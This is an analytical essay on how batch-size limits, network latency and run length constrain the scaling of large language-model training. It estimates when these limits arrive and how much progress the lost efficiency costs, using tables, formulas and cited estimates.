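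Training times for the largest language models have grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the economic limit around May 2027, though the interval around that estimate runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so to sustain that growth past the limit, developers would have to replace that third, probably with more chips.

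Lengthening a run from 3 months to 8.6 raises the latency wall eightfold. The increase is larger in the calculation with a fixed time per update, where 2.9 times as many updates allow about 53 times the compute at the same overhead. This gain can be had only once, and it could shrink. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run length would fall below six months. Faster progress in algorithms therefore shortens the deadline that the capping argument depends on, although it also makes each FLOP more useful.

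The 8.6-month figure assumes that a developer can use only the chips and methods available at the start of the run. Epoch AI thinks developers can add new chips partway through, so the estimate leaves out growth in budgets. Changing the model's architecture partway through is much harder.

### Faster networks

Developers can buy more bandwidth, but they cannot overcome latency by spending more. According to Epoch AI, latency has improved less than the other main measures of chip performance since Nvidia released the V100 in 2017.

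In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations of better hardware, neither cutting all latencies tenfold nor linking every H100 in the cluster at the speed that Nvidia's NVLink provides within a single server did much for efficient scaling by itself. Together, they raised the utilization threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 5 × 10³¹ FLOP. A tenfold cut in latency is about as much as they expect from anything like current technology, because a message between chips would then take only several times as long as a read from a chip's own memory.

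Large batches also help with latency because they let engineers use more data parallelism and less tensor parallelism. Data parallelism incurs the network delay only about twice per update, while tensor parallelism incurs it several times per layer.

### Wider and shallower models

Layers must run in sequence, but engineers can split a wide layer across many chips. Putting the same number of parameters in half as many layers therefore halves the minimum time per update.

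Nobody seems to know how much quality a model would lose if developers made it wider instead of deeper. Hoffmann and colleagues did not test whether adding depth was the best way to enlarge their models, so the trend toward depth may only reflect custom. Zhang and colleagues enlarged a 151-million-parameter model fourfold in two ways, by making it twice as wide and by making it four times as deep. The critical batch size was about the same for both. Choosing width over depth therefore should not reduce the batch size a developer can use efficiently, at least among small models.

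Models at the latency wall would have extreme shapes, though. A 100-layer model with 400 trillion parameters would represent each token with about 700,000 numbers, 58 times as many as Falcon-180B used. Epoch AI thinks developers are more likely to find ways to use larger batches than to hold depth constant.

### Sparse models and longer training

The latency wall limits how many tokens a training run can process. With a 4-million-token batch and 100 layers, that limit is about 8 quadrillion tokens in three months. How much compute this represents depends on how many parameters process each token.

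Sparse (mixture-of-experts) models often train on far more than 20 tokens per active parameter, as Beam did. Marin, an open research project, is another well-documented case. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the model has 23 billion active parameters and trains on 18 trillion tokens, and pretraining is scheduled to run from September 2 to December 1, 2026. The run uses about 783 tokens per active parameter and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the same compute, a dense model following the 20-token rule would train on about 2.9 trillion tokens, a sixth as many.

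Runs with Marin's ratio would reach the latency wall at 1/39 of the compute. At 2.4 seconds per update, their token overhead would reach 20% at about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is already about the size of the largest runs, instead of 3 × 10²⁸.

Two things weaken this result. First, a run of 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP with Marin's ratio would need about 320 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Marin uses. Developers are unlikely to have that much good text, so they would have to make the model larger, which lowers the ratio. Second, sparse models learn more per FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, an analysis on LessWrong, estimates the gain over a dense model at about three times when one parameter in 8 is active and six times when one in 30 is. A sparse run stopped by the wall has therefore used fewer FLOP than a dense one, but the difference in how much the two have learned is smaller.

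Sparse models might also tolerate larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the useful batch grows with the square root of the sparsity, which exactly cancels the loss in their formula. On that assumption, a model like Beam, with one parameter in 21 active, should use about 29 million tokens per batch. Reflection was willing to use 50 million, but that doesn't show how much learning was lost by using the larger batch.

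Training on fewer tokens per parameter has the opposite effect. Epoch AI dismissed this way around the limit because, under the Chinchilla law, it yields less capability from the same compute. That objection is weaker if text runs out. *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (Vegesna, Baron and colleagues, 2026) found that when the amount of data is fixed, the best model size keeps growing with compute. Extrapolating its law to 5 trillion tokens of text and 10²⁹ FLOP gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla rule, spread over an ensemble of separately trained models.

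By the usual formula for compute, each model in that ensemble would process about 10 trillion tokens, roughly two passes over the text. A single dense model trained under the 20-token rule with the same compute would need about 580 trillion. If overhead is held constant under Zhang and colleagues' law, the ensemble needs about a ninth as many sequential updates as the single model, and its members do not have to exchange gradients. This extrapolates far beyond any completed run, but it suggests that a shortage of text would ease the limit on updates. Min's results with repeated data are evidence against this, because models that were small relative to the compute did best with very many updates.

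### How near the largest runs are

Companies rarely publish the compute behind their largest models, so outside estimates vary. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Parekh's *AI* (2026) cites a New York Times estimate of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* estimates that the largest current run, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

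The most capable models are not always the largest. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, quotes Anthropic as saying that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. In a reply, the forecaster Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable could be exceptions.

The next table starts from 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP and uses Epoch AI's estimate that the compute of the largest language-model runs grows about fivefold a year.

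| Limit for a dense, three-month run | FLOP | Multiple of the largest current run | Years at current growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization threshold, original estimate | 2 × 10²⁸ | 15 | 1.7 |
| Utilization threshold, Zhang and colleagues' law | 3 × 10³⁰ | 2,300 | 4.8 |
| Latency wall, original estimate | 2 × 10³¹ | 15,000 | 6.0 |
| Latency wall, batch growing at the rate in Zhang and colleagues' law | 2 × 10³³ | 1.5 million | 8.9 |

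Only the first of these limits is close. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that a model will be trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028, which equals the original utilization threshold. The hardware is on a similar schedule. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects one Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. If GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a common estimate, that site could do about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

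Cost could stop training runs from growing before latency does. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars at the September 2024 rental price of about $3.50 an hour for an H100. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP will be feasible by 2030, which is 100 times below the original latency wall.

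The batch sizes already in use also make the original utilization threshold look too low. A dense, compute-optimal model trained with 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP of effective compute would have about 13 trillion parameters and need about 260 trillion tokens. With DeepSeek-V4 Pro's batch of 94 million tokens, the overhead would be about 18% under Zhang and colleagues' law. The run would take 3.2 million updates, or one every 2.4 seconds to finish in three months, which is the same pace as Beam.

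Keeping that pace would be very hard to engineer. At 40% utilization, it would take about 7.5 million chips capable of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, over a thousand times as many as Beam used. Finding enough text would also be hard, since 260 trillion tokens is 14 times what Marin trains on. The 2028 forecast already assumes that developers will have 4.5 times less data than they would like.

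## What the lost efficiency costs in compute, time and progress

Even a run far below the latency wall needs more tokens to reach the same loss when its batch is large, but it finishes sooner. The best batch size therefore depends partly on how much the developer values the time saved.

### Finishing sooner or spending less

Let x be the batch size as a multiple of B_crit, which on the standard trade-off curve is also the token overhead. The compute a run needs is proportional to 1 + x, and the number of updates is proportional to 1 + 1/x. If the developer adds chips in step with the batch, each update takes as long as before. Enlarging the batch by 1% then adds x/(1 + x) percent to the compute and takes 1/(1 + x) percent off the training time. Dividing one by the other gives the price of speed:

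finishing 1% sooner costs x% more compute

Suppose a run takes 100 days and its chips cost $200 million. At a fifth of B_crit, saving one day costs about $400,000. At B_crit it costs $2 million, and at three times B_crit it costs $6 million. A developer who values a day at $1 million should train at about half of B_crit, while a company that expects to earn several million dollars a day from the new model has reason to exceed B_crit. The real cost of saving a day is higher, because adding chips usually lowers the utilization of each chip.

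### Smaller models trained on more text

The developer can also change the model's size, because many combinations of parameters and training tokens reach the same loss. Bergsma and colleagues worked out which combinations to choose when both time and compute matter. They fitted a Chinchilla-type loss formula to their runs at the best batch sizes and used it to calculate how many tokens models with 150 million to 2.1 billion parameters would need to reach a loss of 2.6. The smallest would need 600 tokens per parameter and the largest would need 2.

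They then enlarged the batch for each model in the calculation and added the extra tokens that the trade-off curve requires, taking B_crit from their data law. The time-compute frontier consists of the combinations of model, tokens and batch size for which no other combination both trains faster and uses less compute.

The batch a developer can afford depends on the budget. If a model needs compute C at small batches and the developer is willing to spend Ĉ, then

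B = (Ĉ/C − 1) × B_crit

A model near 20 tokens per parameter has the lowest C, so it leaves the most spare compute for a larger batch. A smaller model trained on more text has a higher B_crit, so the same spare compute allows a larger batch. The table is calculated from the exponents that Bergsma and colleagues fitted. All the models in it reach the same loss, and every figure is relative to the model that needs the least compute. The last two columns give the shortest possible training time with an unlimited budget, under two assumptions about hardware.

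| Model size | Tokens | Compute at small batches | B_crit | Shortest time if a model twice as large takes twice as long per update | Shortest time if model size does not affect update time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.56× | 1.13× | 0.77× | 1.47× | 0.73× |
| 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5× | 2.4× | 1.20× | 1.50× | 0.80× | 1.60× |
| 0.25× | 11× | 2.7× | 3.0× | 0.90× | 3.6× |

Under the first assumption, the half-size model finishes up to 20% sooner, but only if the developer uses more than about twice the minimum compute. A model 20% below the size that minimizes compute needs only 1.6% more compute at small batches, and it becomes the faster choice once the developer uses about 18% more than the minimum. Models above the compute-minimizing size are never the better choice, since they need more compute and have a lower B_crit.

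Bergsma and colleagues conclude that a model trained at B_crit under the 20-token rule is undertrained, because it learns only as much from 20 tokens per parameter as it would from 10 in small batches. They advise developers who need large batches to pick a model that would get at least 20 tokens per parameter in a small-batch run, then add the extra tokens that large batches require. Their 266-million-parameter model, which beat the 610-million one at large batches, fits this advice because it trained on 80 tokens per parameter.

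The last column reverses the ranking, because only the number of updates matters there. The double-size model finishes 27% sooner than the one that uses the least compute. Min's maps of GPU counts and deadlines also measure time in updates, so they depend on the same assumption.

Real hardware lies between these extremes. Bergsma and colleagues found that doubling the model size doubled the time per update, but they trained on Cerebras machines, one of which could train the 610-million-parameter model in about six hours. Their result is weak evidence about a cluster of thousands of GPUs, and their calculation leaves out communication delays. A company that will serve the model to many users has a further reason to choose the smaller model.

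### Effective compute and months of delay

Effective compute is the compute a run uses, discounted for the tokens lost to its large batch:

effective compute = compute spent / (1 + token overhead)

A run that spends 10²⁷ FLOP with an overhead of 44% learns as much as a small-batch run of 6.9 × 10²⁶. Its developer could have reached the same result earlier, if small batches had been fast enough. To express the loss as time, suppose that the compute of the largest runs grows by a factor g each year. After t years it has grown by g^t, and the developer has made up for the waste once g^t equals 1 + overhead. So

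delay in years = ln(1 + overhead) / ln(g)

The result depends on the growth factor, which Epoch AI put at 4 to 5 a year for 2010 to 2024. The largest known run in late 2024 had used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates for the largest run of late 2026 range from nearly 10²⁷ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That implies growth by a factor of 4.5 to 5.1 a year since late 2024, so the old factor still seems about right for the very largest runs.

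This may not remain true. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Compute spending at leading companies has grown faster. You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) puts the yearly growth at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

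They can do so because other organizations hold most of the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But if a company started with an eighth of the total and its compute grew fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would hold half of the total after about three years. Growth in the largest runs will probably have to slow towards the growth in chip supply within a few years, unless companies give a growing share of their chips to a single run.

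Better algorithms also add to effective compute, since they let a run learn more from the same number of operations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The table gives the delay in months for three growth factors. The overheads of 20%, 44% and 130% come from the earlier calculation in which the number of updates cannot rise.

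| Yearly growth factor | 20% overhead | 44% overhead | 130% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (chip supply) | 2.4 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| 4.5 (largest training runs) | 1.5 | 2.9 | 6.6 |
| 15 (chip supply and sixfold algorithms) | 0.8 | 1.6 | 3.7 |

When compute grows more slowly, the same waste delays a developer longer, because the missing chips take longer to arrive. The estimated delay is shorter if algorithmic progress is included, because better methods help make up for the waste in the meantime.

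The formula covers only compute. A developer with a token overhead of 44% also needs 44% more text, and waiting for chips won't help if the good text has run out.

### A one-off setback or slower growth

If a company's compute grows 4.5-fold a year and its runs always have a 20% overhead, it stays 1.5 months behind where it would be with perfect efficiency. The delay stays constant because the company's effective compute grows just as fast as it would without the overhead.

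An overhead that rises with each generation of models also lowers the growth rate. The next table assumes that compute grows 4.5-fold a year and that no run can make more updates than the first, which has an overhead of 20%.

| Years since the first run | Effective compute | Token overhead | Total delay (months) | Yearly growth in effective compute since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 20% | 1.5 | |
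| 1.7 | 10× | 44% | 2.9 | 4.0× |
| 3.5 | 100× | 130% | 6.6 | 3.5× |
| 5.3 | 500× | 640% | 16 | 2.4× |

With a constant 20% overhead, effective compute would have grown about 3,100-fold in those 5.3 years, six times as much as with the rising overhead. The slowdown is mild at first and then severe, because the overhead rises steeply as the run approaches the point where no batch is large enough.

The starting date is uncertain by years. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the largest runs would reach the earlier estimate for dense models, 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, around the beginning of 2029. They may already have passed the estimate for sparse models like Marin's, 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

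### Algorithmic progress

Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, worked on the 2018 paper that introduced the trade-off curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. This explains how most of Anthropic's 2026 models, even some that advanced the frontier, could stay below 10²⁶ FLOP.

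A 10²⁶ FLOP run is far from any batch limit. A dense model trained with that much compute on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 18 trillion tokens. Under Zhang and colleagues' law, it can use a batch of 30 million tokens at 20% overhead, which takes about 720,000 updates, or 20 days at Beam's pace. With Marin's ratio of tokens to parameters, the run would take 53 days. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. However, Anthropic's largest models may have exceeded that amount.

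At Ho and colleagues' sixfold yearly rate, a 20% overhead cancels out 1.2 months of algorithmic progress, and a 130% overhead cancels out 5.6 months. Other measurements give a slower rate. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the public recipes and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on easy question-answering benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Combined, that is a reduction of about 1.9-fold a year.

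Training recipes alone, which include optimizers and learning-rate schedules, improved by only about 1.24-fold a year. At that rate, a 20% overhead cancels ten months of progress in recipes. The estimate may not hold for the largest models, because Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and companies keep their best methods private.

Small runs may also not reveal the methods that matter most here. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses innovations that help little at small scale and more as training compute grows. Muon is plausibly one of them, since its advantage over AdamW seems to increase with batch size. Such an optimizer counts as algorithmic progress, but part of its benefit comes from reducing the waste from large batches. Estimates of algorithmic progress may therefore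 already include some recovery of the efficiency lost to large batches. If single runs stopped growing, some algorithmic gains would also never appear.

*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, gives a guess that algorithms account for 60% or 80% of AI progress, which would leave at most 40% or 20% for training compute. In the table of rising overheads, growth in effective compute falls from 4.5-fold to 3.5-fold a year, which is about 17% slower on a logarithmic scale. Overall progress would slow by only 3% to 7% if algorithms kept improving at the same speed.

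### Many runs instead of one

A company that splits its chips among a hundred experiments, instead of putting them all into one run, can use a much smaller batch for each experiment. In the calculation with a fixed number of updates, a run with 100 times the effective compute wastes 57% of its tokens, compared with 17% for the smaller run. A hundred small models can't replace a large one, but the experiments can find methods that improve the next large model.

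Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt for how experiments turn into progress:

software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose a company puts 20% of its compute into its largest run and 50% into experiments. An overhead of 20% wastes a sixth of the large run, or 3.3% of the company's compute. Moving that compute to experiments would increase experiment compute by 6.7% and, according to the formula, make software progress 3% faster. This gain is small, and the company would have to train its largest model more slowly to get it.

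Reinforcement learning, the other large use of chips outside pretraining, has raised capabilities a great deal without any improvement in pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149.

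The timing of overall progress is also consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup began roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning. Large batches waste rollouts in reinforcement learning too, but they limit a cluster less directly there.

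### A minor tax or a tightening limit

One reading of this evidence is that large batches add only a minor overhead. The overheads estimated earlier for recent models with very large batches were 48% for Kimi K2 and 67% for DeepSeek-V4 Pro. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, these overheads are equivalent to delays of three and four months. Kimi K2's real overhead is probably lower because it used Muon.

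Recent pretraining results also show that any lost efficiency has not kept progress from speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined the losses that OpenAI published for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and since then it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This doesn't prove that the runs were efficient, because better data or methods could hide a growing waste of tokens.

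The other reading is that batch size will limit scaling as clusters grow faster than the usable batch. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year at 20 tokens per parameter, then under Zhang and colleagues' law the batch can grow only 1.42-fold a year at constant overhead, so each year's run needs 1.49 times as many updates as the last. So far, developers have handled most of that increase by training for longer. Run lengths have grown about 1.4-fold a year, so the time per update has had to shrink by only about 6% a year.

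Training runs will probably reach their maximum economic length around 2027, and adding chips would not reduce the number of updates. To keep the overhead constant after that, engineers would have to cut the time per update by a third every year, even as models keep getting larger.

The evidence from 2026 favors the first reading, because companies are making rapid progress with runs well below the size at which the second would apply. The second reading depends on forecasts about dense models that nobody has trained, and on companies continuing to put most of their new chips into one run. If the largest runs grew only as fast as chip supply, which grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of updates they need would grow 1.27-fold a year, and each update would have to get about 22% shorter every year instead of a third shorter.
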